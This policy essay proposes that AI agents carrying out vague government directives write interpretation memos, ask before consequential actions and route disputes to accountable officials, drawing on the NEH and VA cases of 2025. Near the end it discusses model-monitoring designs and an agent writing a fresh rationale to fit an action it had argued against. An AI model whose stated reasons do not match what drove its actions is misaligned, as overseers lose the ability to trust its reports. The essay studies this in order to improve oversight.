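# Interpretation Memos and Clarification Duties for AI Agents Carrying Out Government Directives

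## The problem of vague orders and the three proposed duties

A directive is an instruction from someone with authority over a government agency, such as an executive order from the President, a memo from a department's secretary, or a manager's assignment to a team. Many directives are vague, so someone has to decide what they require before anyone can carry them out. Officials have ordinarily made that decision. Agencies are now trying out AI agents, which are AI systems that can plan and take actions through software as well as answer questions, and an agent given a vague directive faces the same decision. Three duties could govern how it decides. The agent would write down its interpretation, ask a human before acting on a doubtful interpretation with serious consequences, and refer disputes about meaning to a named official who is accountable for the outcome.

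The issuer is the official or office that gave the directive. A reading is one meaning of the directive, precise enough to determine which actions it calls for.

An invented example shows how far apart two readings can lie. An agency head orders staff to "cancel grants that do not serve our priorities" within 30 days. The agency has 1,200 grants and a published list of priorities. Under Reading A, a grant fails if its subject falls outside the list, and 90 grants do. Under Reading B, a grant also fails if its abstract, the short public summary of the project, names no priority. That adds 250 grants, for a total of 340. Both readings cancel the same 90 and spare the same 860, so the disagreement concerns 250 grants, about a fifth of the portfolio. Some of their holders may be doing exactly what the agency wants and never thought to mention it in an abstract. Nothing in the eight words of the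 order decides the matter. (Other doubts lurk in them too. "Cancel" could mean stopping payment now or declining to renew, and "our priorities" could mean the list or last week's speech.)

### How officials settle what an order means

Some explanations for vagueness are easy to guess, though they are common sense more than findings. An agency head in a hurry may not have thought about abstracts at all. Advisers who disagree about how many grants to cut can all accept the word "priorities". An issuer who expects lawsuits may want someone else to draw up the list and take the blame for it.

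There is better evidence for delegation. *The Diffuse Executive* (Bernstein and Rodríguez, 2023) draws on interviews with 39 current and former officials from 11 US agencies, including political appointees, career civil servants, lawyers and subject experts. The officials often understood the President's overarching values but rarely knew his preference on any specific policy question, and they agreed that on many questions he probably had none. Appointees often pursued their own projects. The main exception in the interviews was the White House's close direction of rules under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Even there, its control consisted mostly of scheduling and testing whether the agency could defend each choice in later litigation.

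A vague directive may therefore have no existing correct reading to find. If staff asked the agency head about the 250 grants, she might have to decide on the spot because she had never considered them. Bernstein and Rodríguez similarly found, at a larger scale, that priorities took shape during policymaking and did not always come before it.

A policy decision typically involved dozens of people with different training from every level of the hierarchy, along with other agencies, members of Congress and private parties whom the policy would affect. Lawyers checked that an initiative had a plausible basis in statute and often required changes to the initiative. Career staff knew how the agency had understood a phrase before, and that past usage helped establish what the phrase meant. *Working with Statutes* (Bernstein and Rodríguez, 2025) describes agencies as long-term custodians of the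 laws they administer, a role that outlasts any one governing coalition.

This research concerns policymaking, much of it slow, and a cancellation order with a 30-day deadline leaves less time for conversation. The interviewees were also describing their own work, which people tend to describe favorably, and the two scholars use the findings in a dispute over how much control the President should have over officials. Still, the findings apply fairly well to the grants. One program officer phones the agency head's office to ask whether silence in an abstract counts. A lawyer checks whether the terms of the grants permit cancellation on that ground. Someone remembers what the agency did under a similar order six years ago. Someone else thinks the order is foolish and works through her share of the list very slowly. It is hard to know how much of this gets recorded, since a phone call leaves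 no record unless one of the callers makes a note.

### What changes when an agent does the reading

Suppose 30 program officers each handle 40 of the grants. Some would follow Reading A, some Reading B, and a few would ask. Similar projects would be treated differently, which is unfair to the grant holders, but the inconsistency would also help reveal the problem, because someone would ask why one officer sent far more letters than another. An agent can apply Reading B to all 1,200 grants in one run, producing 340 letters in the same form and on the same ground. Nothing in the letters would show that 250 of them depended on a choice between readings.

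Consistency is useful because a single reading, once someone knows what it is, is easier to correct than thirty unwritten habits. But an agent that judges the grants one at a time without first settling on a reading may be inconsistent, treating a silent abstract as fatal in one case and harmless in the next.

The agent also works without colleagues to check what it does. Bernstein and Rodríguez argue in *The Accountable Bureaucrat* that officials' scrutiny of each other's work, and the pairing of civil servants with appointees, secure accountability better than an elected leader's control does. Even if they are wrong about the comparison, those checks are lost when a single program turns an order into letters. Most such systems can keep an audit trail, an automatic log of their inputs, outputs and actions. An investigator could use the log to reconstruct the 340 cancellations but might find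 no sign that a narrower reading of the order was available.

Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* sets out a research agenda based on the hypothesis that, without policy intervention, advances in AI will strengthen the executive branch at the expense of Congress and the courts. Human subordinates can resist an order because their incentives differ from the President's, the law protects them if they refuse to break it, a later administration may prosecute them if they do break it, and they have their own moral and political commitments. The paper argues that there is no reason to expect any of this to apply to AI systems by default, and that there is strong reason to expect developers to optimise them for obedience.

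Their other fears arise from the same scenario. Conscientious employees exposed abuses such as those at Abu Ghraib, but an agent that must guard government secrets would not go to the press. Agents working together could finish an action before a court had time to stop it. The victim of a harmful act online might be unable to tell that a government system was responsible.

The scholars are arguing about how agents would behave by default, and they have no trial of such agents to cite. They write that agents "may be" perfectly obedient. Their list of current problems includes government attempts to coerce AI companies into removing safeguards against misuse, which suggests that at least some present systems have safeguards. They do not treat friction as good in itself, since they grant that a more responsive bureaucracy has real benefits and leave open the question of when friction from human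 decision-making is essential to liberty. The problem with a vague order is somewhat separate from obedience, because a perfectly obedient agent still has to decide whether to cancel 90 grants or 340.

Lawfare also describes AI as a potential "cognitive proxy" that could carry the President's policy preferences into decisions at every level. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Eric Ueland, deputy director for management at the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), suggested using AI on executive orders and other policy documents to keep agencies in line with "presidential direction and presidential intent"; one agency in the health department already reports having tools that flag grants at odds with executive orders. But if the officials whom Bernstein and Rodríguez interviewed are right, the President has no preferences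 on many specific questions, and an agent told to apply presidential intent to those questions would be presenting its own interpretation as the President's.

### Record, ask, route

The duty to record requires the agent to write a dated interpretation memo before it acts, stating which reading it adopted, which readings it rejected, and why. For the grants, the memo might take half a page to describe Readings A and B, give the number of grants under each, and explain the choice between them. Unlike an audit trail, which accumulates automatically, the memo exists only if the agent produces it. It is a separate legal question whether the memo is also a federal record, meaning recorded information that a US agency must keep under the Federal Records Act.

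The duty to ask, or clarification duty, requires the agent to ask a human which reading applies before it takes a consequential action, meaning one that changes someone's rights, money or legal position, or that is hard to undo. The agent could therefore sort 1,200 abstracts into a spreadsheet and work out both lists on its own, but it would have to stop and ask before the letters went out, because cancelling a grant is consequential.

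The duty to route applies when a reading is contested, meaning that the agent, an official or an affected person has given a reason to doubt it. Suppose a university learns that its grant is on the longer list and replies that the project serves a published priority, although the abstract doesn't mention it. Reading B is now contested, and the agent must pass it to an accountable official, a named person who has legal authority to settle the reading and answers for the result. Routing requires more than asking, because a program officer who knows the portfolio might answer the agent's question well and still have no authority to decide what the agency head's order means for 250 grant holders.

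With both asking and routing, the human may become a rubber stamp, approving without the attention or information needed to refuse. A busy official who sees 340 names and a button marked "approve" has been consulted only formally. Officials are also short of time. The judgment in the title of Will (2026), *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, comes from an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture. It is one official's view, but agencies of this kind would have to find the people to review the AI's requests.

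The nearest antecedents of these duties are questions raised in Kolt (2026). *Governing AI Agents* considers a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from a $100,000 investment. May the agent use any platform, or does the instruction carry implicit limits? Must it inform the user of its activities or periodically seek consent, and if so, when and how often? Who is liable when harm occurs? The questions about information, consent and liability resemble the duties of recording, asking and routing, but the setting is commercial and the person giving the instruction is risking their own money. A grant holder, by contrast, bears the loss without having given the instruction.

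Kolt analyzes these problems using the economics of delegation and the common law of agency, the rules for one person acting on another's behalf. Kolt claims that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring, enforcement) may not work well on agents that operate at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret. Kolt therefore argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to support inclusivity, visibility and liability.

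The Lawfare scholars come closest to the duty to route. They ask when requiring a human in the loop is a valuable way to hold individuals accountable for AI actions, and how to strengthen such requirements where they fall short. They leave these questions open and propose none of the three duties. Neither their agenda nor Kolt's set of questions combines recording, asking and routing in one scheme. The case for combining them is therefore an inference from separate arguments, and an agency could adopt any one of the duties without the others.

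### How much AI the federal government uses

OMB's annual inventory of AI uses in US agencies has 3,611 entries for 2025. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) dates this edition to 14 April 2026. Each entry is a "use case", which OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, procures or uses AI for its work. The total is therefore not the number of AI systems or decisions.

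The growth rate depends on the 2024 total used. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105% from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%, and its other figures imply a 2024 total of about 2,130. Part of the rise comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun to list research uses it had left out before.

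Much of the federal AI inventory is not yet in service. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party rebuild of OMB's file, lists 1,040 uses as deployed, 440 in pilot, 1,479 in pre-deployment and 314 retired, with no stage given for another 338. Global Government Forum reports 1,818 uses as deployed or piloted. That is exactly 338 more than the rebuild's total for those two stages, so Global Government Forum probably included the uses with no stage given.

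Agencies classed 445 uses, about 12%, as high-impact, a label that brings obligations such as testing and an appeals process. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings researcher who analysed the data, told FedScoop that this definition is extremely narrow. An agent that drew up the list of 340 grants for an official to sign might well fall outside it, because the agency could argue that the official made the decision. AI Analytics finds an established way to appeal for 16 of the 445 uses. Agencies left the answer blank for 317, which does not mean that no appeal exists.

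The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Brookings notes that it also omits AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body set up by the Trump administration in 2025. OMB's rules let agencies report common uses collectively, such as drafting documents, generating code and sorting email. Experiments can also escape notice. In MeriTalk's *Federal Leaders See AI Gains in Workforce Management, Procurement* (2026), Jennifer Rostami of the General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, says that how agencies are experimenting with AI is not being discussed publicly.

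It is unknown how much of this consists of agents. OMB's reporting form has a field called "AI Classification", but the guidance does not list the choices, and there is no known count of agents from the inventory. The closest figures are from a survey cited in ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026), in which 15% of federal technology executives said their agencies had implemented agentic AI and 53% said they were exploring or piloting it. ServiceNow, a software vendor, sponsored the survey, and the percentages are shares of executives, not of AI uses.

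Most of the examples in the same article are modest. Agents at the Food and Drug Administration help with meetings and product reviews. Those at the Department of Veterans Affairs collect patient information for a contact center, and their supplier, Salesforce, says they will also automate benefits verification. At the Internal Revenue Service, agents process requests in the Office of Chief Counsel and two other offices. A Salesforce executive said that they will not disburse funds or make final decisions. If that holds, they will not take most kinds of consequential action.

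## Recorded cases of software applying a vague order

In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) twice turned a vague presidential order into instructions for a language model, once to review humanities grants and once to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). They passed the output to the people deciding what to cancel. The models only sorted items, and people sent the letters or made the cuts, so neither system was an AI agent. But applying each order still required choosing an interpretation, and both cases left enough evidence to show how that happened.

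### Humanities grants: the orders and two readings

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for scholarship, museums and public programs. The fullest account of what happened there is federal judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered agency heads to "terminate, to the maximum extent allowed by law" offices, programs and grants concerned with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or environmental justice. In a separate order that day, he told them to end federal funding of "gender ideology", which the order defined. On 26 February he gave agencies 30 days to review their existing contracts and grants in consultation with DOGE. Agencies were to end or modify these contracts and grants, where appropriate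 and lawful, to cut spending or to "advance the policies of my Administration".

A humanities agency then had to decide when a grant for a book or an exhibition counted as a DEI grant. The January order also told agencies to identify grantees who had received money to provide or advance DEI programs, services or activities. That wording suggests a narrow reading, in which a DEI grant pays for such an activity. A wide reading would cover any grant whose subject touches on race, sex or a minority. A grant for a history of the boarding schools that the government ran for Native American children would probably count as a DEI grant only on the wide reading.

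NEH staff first rated the grants awarded since January 2021 as low, medium, high or not applicable, according to how closely each seemed to involve the subjects in the orders. Nobody lost a grant at this stage. On 13 March Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, sent the staff's spreadsheet to Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE, who were both in their twenties and had never worked in government or administered grants.

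Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot" and sorted the results under "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he later admitted were subjective. To find more candidates among the grants that NEH staff had marked not applicable, he used ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot. According to the exhibit list published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), a plaintiff in the later lawsuit, he submitted 1,162 descriptions with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and an explanation of less than 120 characters.

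Fox chose the test, "relate at all", which is about as wide as a test can be, but he left the meaning of "DEI" to ChatGPT. He gave it no definition, and the government admitted in court that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

ChatGPT's answers were often bizarre. It answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" display, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of ancient Roman laws, and the digitizing of old Boston Pops concerts. Its explanation for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes mentioned no social group and ended in "#DEI". It answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans but no for a program of war literature for veterans and others in West Texas, with the explanation that the program "focuses on veterans".

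McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred what the two men wanted and given it to them. That is speculation, since nobody appears to have tested it, and the wording of the question explains a good deal on its own. The question asked whether a project related to DEI "at all", and almost any humanities project does, at least a little. McMahon herself notes that descriptions with general references to history, culture or identity frequently got a yes.

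### Who decided, and what they wrote down

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into spreadsheets with a yes-or-no column and a column headed "DEI Rationale". According to ACLS, he simply entered as DEI any grant that NEH staff had flagged as at risk. The rationale column looks a little like an interpretation memo, but each entry explained only why one grant counted as DEI, and none defined the term or mentioned that a narrower definition was available.

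Congress gave authority over NEH grants to the agency's chair, acting with the advice of an expert council. Nobody told Michael McDonald, the acting chair, that the rationales came from ChatGPT, and he testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for the job. He noticed that some of the rationales made no sense. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was "no justification" for cancelling a grant where the rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

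They had also been hurrying McDonald. The day before, Fox had written to him that "we're getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House or its budget office, and that the line was a tactic to speed things up.

Between 1 and 3 April, more than 1,400 grantees received termination letters for awards worth over $100 million. DOGE staff wrote the letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from addresses outside the NEH's email system. One version cites the agency's "needs and priorities" and another executive order, of 19 February, about eliminating activities that no statute requires, but it does not mention DEI. A grantee who received that version could not have disputed the reading, because nothing in the letter revealed it.

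The reading of the order had also widened beyond DEI. Wolfson testified that Fox and Cavanaugh made clear they wanted any grants that "didn't fit the priorities of the new administration". On the day they first met the NEH's leaders, Cavanaugh had sent McDonald a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants", which listed 1,295 awards with about $322 million unspent. The final cancellation lists included about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 Biden-era awards were kept. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that DOGE marked as DEI and ended on that ground alone, which leaves roughly 400 that it cancelled without the label.

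### How the ChatGPT review came to light

The grantees' organizations sued in May 2025. The government gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision, and none of them described the selection criteria, the keyword search or the use of generative AI. In December McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to supplement it. About 3,700 more documents followed, and the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, Wolfson and McDonald under oath in January 2026.

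In the *Video-Recorded Deposition of Justin Fox* (2026), filed with the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, Fox says that his messages to DOGE colleagues on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, were deleted automatically under the default setting. He also says that he never searched his personal phone for relevant material because he had not used it for NEH work. McMahon declined to penalize the government for the lost messages because the plaintiffs had won without them and had not shown that anyone meant to keep them out of the case.

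On 7 May 2026 the judge ruled that the grant terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no statutory authority to make them. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia (2026), she permanently barred the government from giving effect to the terminations, and the NEH has begun restoring the grants. The decision comes from a single trial court. Because it rests on constitutional and statutory limits, it does not settle whether the agency's stated reasons were sufficient under administrative law.

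The government had attributed any sorting by viewpoint to ChatGPT. McMahon answered that DOGE chose the tool, wrote the question and adopted the results. Neither Fox nor the government could identify a grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. McMahon held that once officials adopt a model's classifications in an official action, those classifications are the government's own. If other courts follow her, an agency that lets software choose how to read an order is unlikely to escape responsibility by saying that no official made the choice.

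She also held that the accuracy of the labels made no legal difference. Many of them were absurd, but DOGE would have violated the First Amendment even with a coherent definition of DEI, because it was cancelling existing grants for the viewpoint it thought they expressed.

### Veterans Affairs contracts

DOGE's reviewer at the VA, which provides health care and benefits to veterans, was Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government. He had to work within the February order's 30-day limit, and by his count the department had 90,000 contracts. According to ProPublica's investigation, republished by Truthout, he thought a manual review was impossible in that time and had doubts even about an automated one. He finished the first version of his tool on his second day, using AI to help write the code.

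The order's aims, to cut spending and promote efficiency, do not determine which contracts to cut. In his prompt, the written instructions to the model, Lavingia told it to label a contract "munchable", his word for one that could be cut, unless the contract was "directly supporting patient care", according to the ProPublica article quoted in beSpacific's *Inside the AI Prompts DOGE Used to “Munch” Contracts*. The Independent, which also relies on ProPublica, describes a different criterion, whether VA staff could do the work themselves.

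The two criteria can conflict. VA staff could in principle do the work of temporary nurses, who support patients directly, but hospital employees can't replace an internet provider, even though it treats nobody. The model labeled a contract for internet service as cancelable, a mistake ProPublica attributed to unclear and conflicting instructions. Lavingia had anticipated part of the problem. His prompt, as reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, told the model to spare electronic medical records and other health IT "directly supporting patient care", but the model still had to decide how direct the support had to be. Experts who reviewed the code also found that he had not clearly defined "core medical/benefits". Like Fox, he told the model to cut DEI programs without defining DEI.

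Some of the tool's errors would have occurred even with better definitions. It used outdated, inexpensive models and, according to the ProPublica report excerpted in The Jackpot's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, produced made-up contract sizes. Most of the experts ProPublica consulted thought that off-the-shelf models with so little information about how the VA works should never have been used for the task.

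Lavingia told ProPublica that he gave VA employees a list with the contracts labeled "munchable" at the top, and that no contract ended "without human review". Many people inside the department said they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Both accounts may be true, since people may well have reviewed the list even though staff had no way to find out who was responsible for a particular cancellation. The department's press secretary praised DOGE's work on vetting the contracts.

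Journalists revealed the tool. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), ProPublica's reporters had both the script and its results, so they could trace errors to the passages that allowed them. Brandon Roberts, one of the reporters, found the prompt long, confusing and full of ambiguities. Lavingia spoke to them openly and published the full prompt on his GitHub page. He conceded that there had been mistakes and told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." Senators also questioned the VA's use of AI after the tool was revealed.

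His prompt was in one respect a better record than anything the NEH produced, because it stated what the model should cut and keep. But it was written to instruct the model, and it did not explain why "directly supporting patient care" was a fair interpretation of the President's order or list the other interpretations he could have chosen. A VA employee who received only the sorted list would have seen which contracts were marked "munchable" without knowing what the word meant.

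### What a memo or a question would have changed

At the VA, asking a question would probably have helped. Nothing suggests that Lavingia wanted to disconnect hospitals from the internet. He did not know enough to see that his wording allowed it, and almost anyone who had worked in a hospital could have told him. He could not have asked about 90,000 contracts one by one, but he could have asked whether the patient-care test covered internet service, power and building maintenance. The answer would have applied to every contract of those types.

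With a memo attached to the list, VA reviewers could have seen which test the model had applied and where that test was doubtful, so they would have known which entries to distrust. Lavingia might also have noticed, while writing the memo, that he was using more than one test. But if the department's leaders wanted a particular contract gone, they would have answered any clarifying question the way they preferred, and the memo would have recorded that answer.

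The NEH case is less encouraging. A memo there would have needed only a few lines to state that DOGE read "DEI grant" as any grant that relates at all to DEI, that it rejected the narrower reading, and how many grants fell under each. McDonald would have learned about the test and about ChatGPT before his name went on the letters. He could then have objected to the reading as a whole instead of having to pick out individual rationales that looked weak. The plaintiffs might also have learned the method months earlier, although the government left everything about ChatGPT out of the 27 documents it first produced and might have left out the memo too.

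Probably none of this would have saved the grants. If ChatGPT had asked Fox whether a project counts as DEI because it concerns one racial group, his testimony suggests he would have said yes. Asked about a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black citizens of Louisiana in 1873, he agreed that it was DEI and explained, "It's focused on a singular race." McDonald disagreed about the film, but Fox's reading prevailed even though Fox had no legal authority over the grants.

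It is doubtful that a clarifying question would have embarrassed anyone into sparing the whaling museum's grant, because DOGE also cancelled hundreds of Biden-era grants that it had not labelled DEI. Cavanaugh's testimony, quoted by Good Morning America (2026), does not suggest a misunderstanding that a clearer instruction would have fixed. When a lawyer asked whether he regretted that people might have lost important income, he said no, and that reducing the federal deficit mattered more.

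The officials who controlled the process wanted the broad reading, so neither an interpretation memo nor a request for clarification would have stopped them. The dispute reached McDonald, the accountable official, on 1 April and he gave way, so referring it to him would not have stopped them either unless his answer was binding. The grantees got their awards back through a lawsuit, more than a year after the letters went out.

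## Writing the interpretation memo

An interpretation memo should let someone unfamiliar with the case see how the agent interpreted an order and object before the agent acts on it. Ten entries are enough for this, though no agency is known to use such a form. Most of the entries below cover something that the people who ran the 2025 humanities review never wrote down. The expiry date comes from a research design.

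### A sample memo

The memo below is for an order to "cancel grants that do not serve our priorities". The order and the memo's names, dates and figures are invented. The agent completes the memo on 5 March, before any letter goes out.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "Cancel grants that do not serve our priorities." Agency head, email to program offices, 2 March. Deadline: 1 April. |
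| Doubtful term | "Do not serve." Does a grant fail when its abstract names no priority, even if its subject is on the published list? |
| Candidate readings | A: a grant fails if its subject is outside the list. B: a grant also fails if its abstract names no priority. |
| Actions under each | A: 90 cancellation letters. B: 340. Both cancel the same 90 and spare the same 860. Annex 1 lists the other 250. Hard case: a study of river flooding, a listed subject, whose abstract describes only an archive. A keeps it and B cancels it. |
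| Sources consulted | The order; the priorities list of 12 January; the standard grant terms; all 1,200 abstracts; the subject codes that staff assigned when they made the awards. Not consulted: full applications; files on a similar order six years ago, which the agent could not find. |
| Reading chosen, and why | A. The order concerns what grants do, and an abstract is only a summary. Holders of 212 of the 250 grants wrote their abstracts before the list existed. Against A: the short deadline suggests that the agency head wanted a quick test, and checking abstracts is quick. |
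| Confidence | Moderate. In 30 fresh runs on the same documents, the agent chose A 22 times and B 8 times. |
| Questions and answers | To the agency head's chief of staff, 3 March. Does "our priorities" mean the published list? "Yes, the January one." Does "cancel" mean stopping payment now? "Yes." Does a silent abstract count against a grant? No answer yet. The agent will send nothing to the 250 until it has one. |
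| Accountable official | Dana Ruiz, deputy director for grants, under the delegation of 14 January. |
| Expiry | 1 April, or the day the agency head changes the order or the list. |

### What the entries are for

The memo quotes the order because people lose details when they summarize. In its clause on what agencies had to terminate, the January 2025 order behind the humanities cancellations, *Ending Radical and Wasteful Government DEI Programs and Preferencing* (Federal Register, 2025), uses "DEI" for offices, positions and performance requirements, but calls the grants "equity-related." The order is usually described as an order to end DEI grants, and McMahon summarizes it in much that way. Justin Fox of DOGE asked ChatGPT about DEI. Perhaps the two terms cover the same grants, but someone should have had to decide that, and copying out the clause would have raised the question.

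Wherever possible, the agent should take its candidate readings from the order. This order defines neither term, and its wording supports three readings. Under the narrow one, a grant must pay for a DEI activity, while under the wide one, the grant's subject is enough. The third comes from the opening section, which describes DEI as a name for "discrimination programs", so an equity-related grant might be one that pays for discrimination. An agent has not really described the choice if it offers only one reading or pairs a sensible reading with a silly one.

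Counting the actions under each reading shows how much depends on the choice. Hard cases show whether the reading makes sense. ChatGPT marked as DEI a study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs, and also a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, on the ground that it would shed light on "Jewish thought". Had Fox needed to write down in advance that his test would catch these two, he might have changed it. (He might also have left it alone, given what else he was willing to cancel.)

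The sources missing from the list matter as much as those on it. Fox's colleague Cavanaugh testified that they looked only at the short descriptions in a spreadsheet, not at the grant applications or the projects' websites. McMahon found no sign that either man had read the law that created the agency. That law directs the agency to support work reflecting "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", including the culture of minorities, and the President's order required agencies to stay within "applicable law". An entry headed "not consulted" would have shown the omission to Michael McDonald, the acting chair, who had been the agency's general counsel.

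Confidence is the least trustworthy entry if the agent simply states a figure. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it calls 70% certain are right. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, reviews research in which large models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, worse on open-ended ones, and worse again when they had to put their confidence into words. The models tended to be overconfident. Because interpreting a vague order is a very open-ended task, the sample memo instead reports how often the agent reached each reading in repeated runs. Nobody seems to have tried this on government orders, and it measures only how consistent the agent is, since thirty runs out of thirty could repeat the same mistake.

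The memo should quote the questions and answers word for word and name whoever answered, because a paraphrased answer is itself an interpretation. The accountable official must actually have the power to decide. The letters cancelling humanities grants carried McDonald's typed signature, yet the agency's director of research programs told a grantee that the cancellation "was not an agency decision". If the form had required a name and a source of authority, DOGE would have had to let McDonald decide or record that it had taken the decision from him.

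An expiry date keeps an agent from applying an interpretation after the reasons for it no longer hold. It also makes gradual changes in the interpretation easier to see. When the humanities review widened beyond DEI, no document recorded the change. Had the review relied on a dated memo, the broader test would have required a new one.

### Why it comes first, and covers every case at once

An agent that writes its explanation after acting can fit the explanation to the action. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) gives an incidental example from a simulation of populations of language-model agents. The software drew each agent's action at random from the model's probabilities, separately from the answer the model had argued for. Among 92,874 decisions by honest agents whose rationales others could see, the action contradicted the argument 27.2% of the time. When this happened, the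 software discarded the original rationale. In 11.0% of all the decisions it had the model write a new rationale for the action already drawn, and in 16.2% it left the rationale blank. The paper notes that the mismatch results from the simulation's design, so these figures do not measure how often agents contradict themselves in ordinary use. But the model could justify an action it had just argued against, and on file that justification would look consistent with the action.

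The memo's timing also determines whether it is useful to the people it concerns. On 5 March Dana Ruiz can still choose Reading B or neither reading, but by 2 April she can only apologize. In the humanities case, McMahon complained that the government's first set of documents had "no contemporaneous explanation" of how the grants had been selected. Whether a court would accept a memo as that explanation and whether the agency must keep it are separate questions.

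The agency can store the memo where the agent cannot edit it, with a time stamp and a hash (a short code computed from the text, which changes if anyone alters a word). If the agent later learns something that changes its interpretation, it writes version 2, and version 1 stays on file.

One memo should cover all the cases that raise the same doubt. Fox had 1,162 separate rationales. No official reads that many carefully, and none of them mentioned the rule in dispute. With a single memo, Ruiz can spend ten minutes on the only question that determines whether there are 90 cancellations or 340.

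A rule written for 1,200 grants may be wrong for some of them. For example, neither reading anticipates a grant that supports two projects, one on the list and one off it. Before acting on such a grant, the agent should take it out of the batch and either amend the memo or write a new one. If the agent has to do this constantly, the memo's class of grants was too broad.

### How it differs from an audit trail

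The humanities review left something close to an audit trail. One of the spreadsheets that ACLS published pairs the grant descriptions with ChatGPT's answers, and the exact prompt survives. The prompt uses eight words for the question of whether a project relates to DEI and 28 for the form of the answer, including a ban on the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". Even a complete log would not contain a definition of DEI, because nobody supplied one.

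An audit trail includes every event, while a memo requires the agent to pick out the one doubt that matters and commit to an answer. That makes the memo far more useful to a busy official but also easier to get wrong, since the agent may overlook the real ambiguity or describe it unfairly. An investigator could catch such errors by using the audit trail to check whether the memo came before the letters, whether the agent opened the documents it listed, and whether the 30 runs took place.

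### Designs that tie each action to a declared intent

The nearest published design starts from a human's instruction rather than an agent's interpretation. Haryanto's *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, a position paper for an AAAI 2026 workshop, proposes that an agent may act only under an "Intent", a machine-readable mandate that a responsible person writes beforehand. An Intent contains a plain-language goal, strict limits that an ordinary program can check (in one example, that a company keeps at least six months of cash), guidance for borderline cases, an expiry date, and the name of the person who takes over when a case falls outside the mandate. The agent cannot write, change or revoke an Intent.

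A planning model picks an Intent, proposes an action and cites specific evidence to justify it. A conventional program then checks the strict limits. If the action passes, a second language model judges whether it respects the guidance and the goal. The second model can block the action, but it cannot override a block by the program. The system logs every step and links each action to its Intent and its evidence. If the evidence changes, the system marks the actions that relied on it as stale and blocks them until the planner has reworked them. In the grants case, if the agency published a new priorities list on 20 March, the system would stop every unsent letter based on the January list.

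The design has difficulty with vague orders because nobody has written an Intent for them. Haryanto anticipates the objection that the design merely replaces the problem of aligning a model with the problem of writing perfect mandates, and replies that humans should decide policy and software should enforce it. That answer is reasonable for a company's finance chief, who can write down a cash limit, but less so for an agency head who has never thought about abstracts. Haryanto also lists the planner's exploitation of vague wording as a way the design could fail, offers the second model as a partial defense, and concedes that no language captures everything a person intends.

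The two ideas combine fairly naturally. The agent would draft the readings, an official would approve one, and the approved reading would become the Intent for everything that follows. This combination is an inference from the two designs, and Haryanto does not propose it.

The paper did not test its design. The stress tests it presents as validation are hypothetical scenarios, such as an adversary writing a limit that requires only 45 minutes of cash. For future work, it proposes three simulated settings (company finances, medical triage and city government) and six measures, including how many unauthorized actions go through and how long an outside reviewer needs to reconstruct a decision. Building the system would probably expose problems that are hard to see in the written description. For instance, the text says the system records each decision before anything reaches an operator, but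 the sample algorithm shows the operator the action before writing the log entry. An agency that copied the algorithm would lose the one feature that makes a record hard to tailor.

Haryanto mentions related proposals, including "Policy Cards", which state limits in machine-readable form and require human approval at certain points. Haryanto says none of them ties every action to a mandate with a human author, an expiry date and a named authority.

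### Whether the memo is true

Even if the sample memo is clear, early and complete, it may not give the agent's real reason for choosing Reading A. The agent says it chose A because an abstract is only a summary, but it might have done so because A came first in a list, or because something in its operating instructions inclined it to caution. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what drove the output. They have tested for this mostly in the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering.

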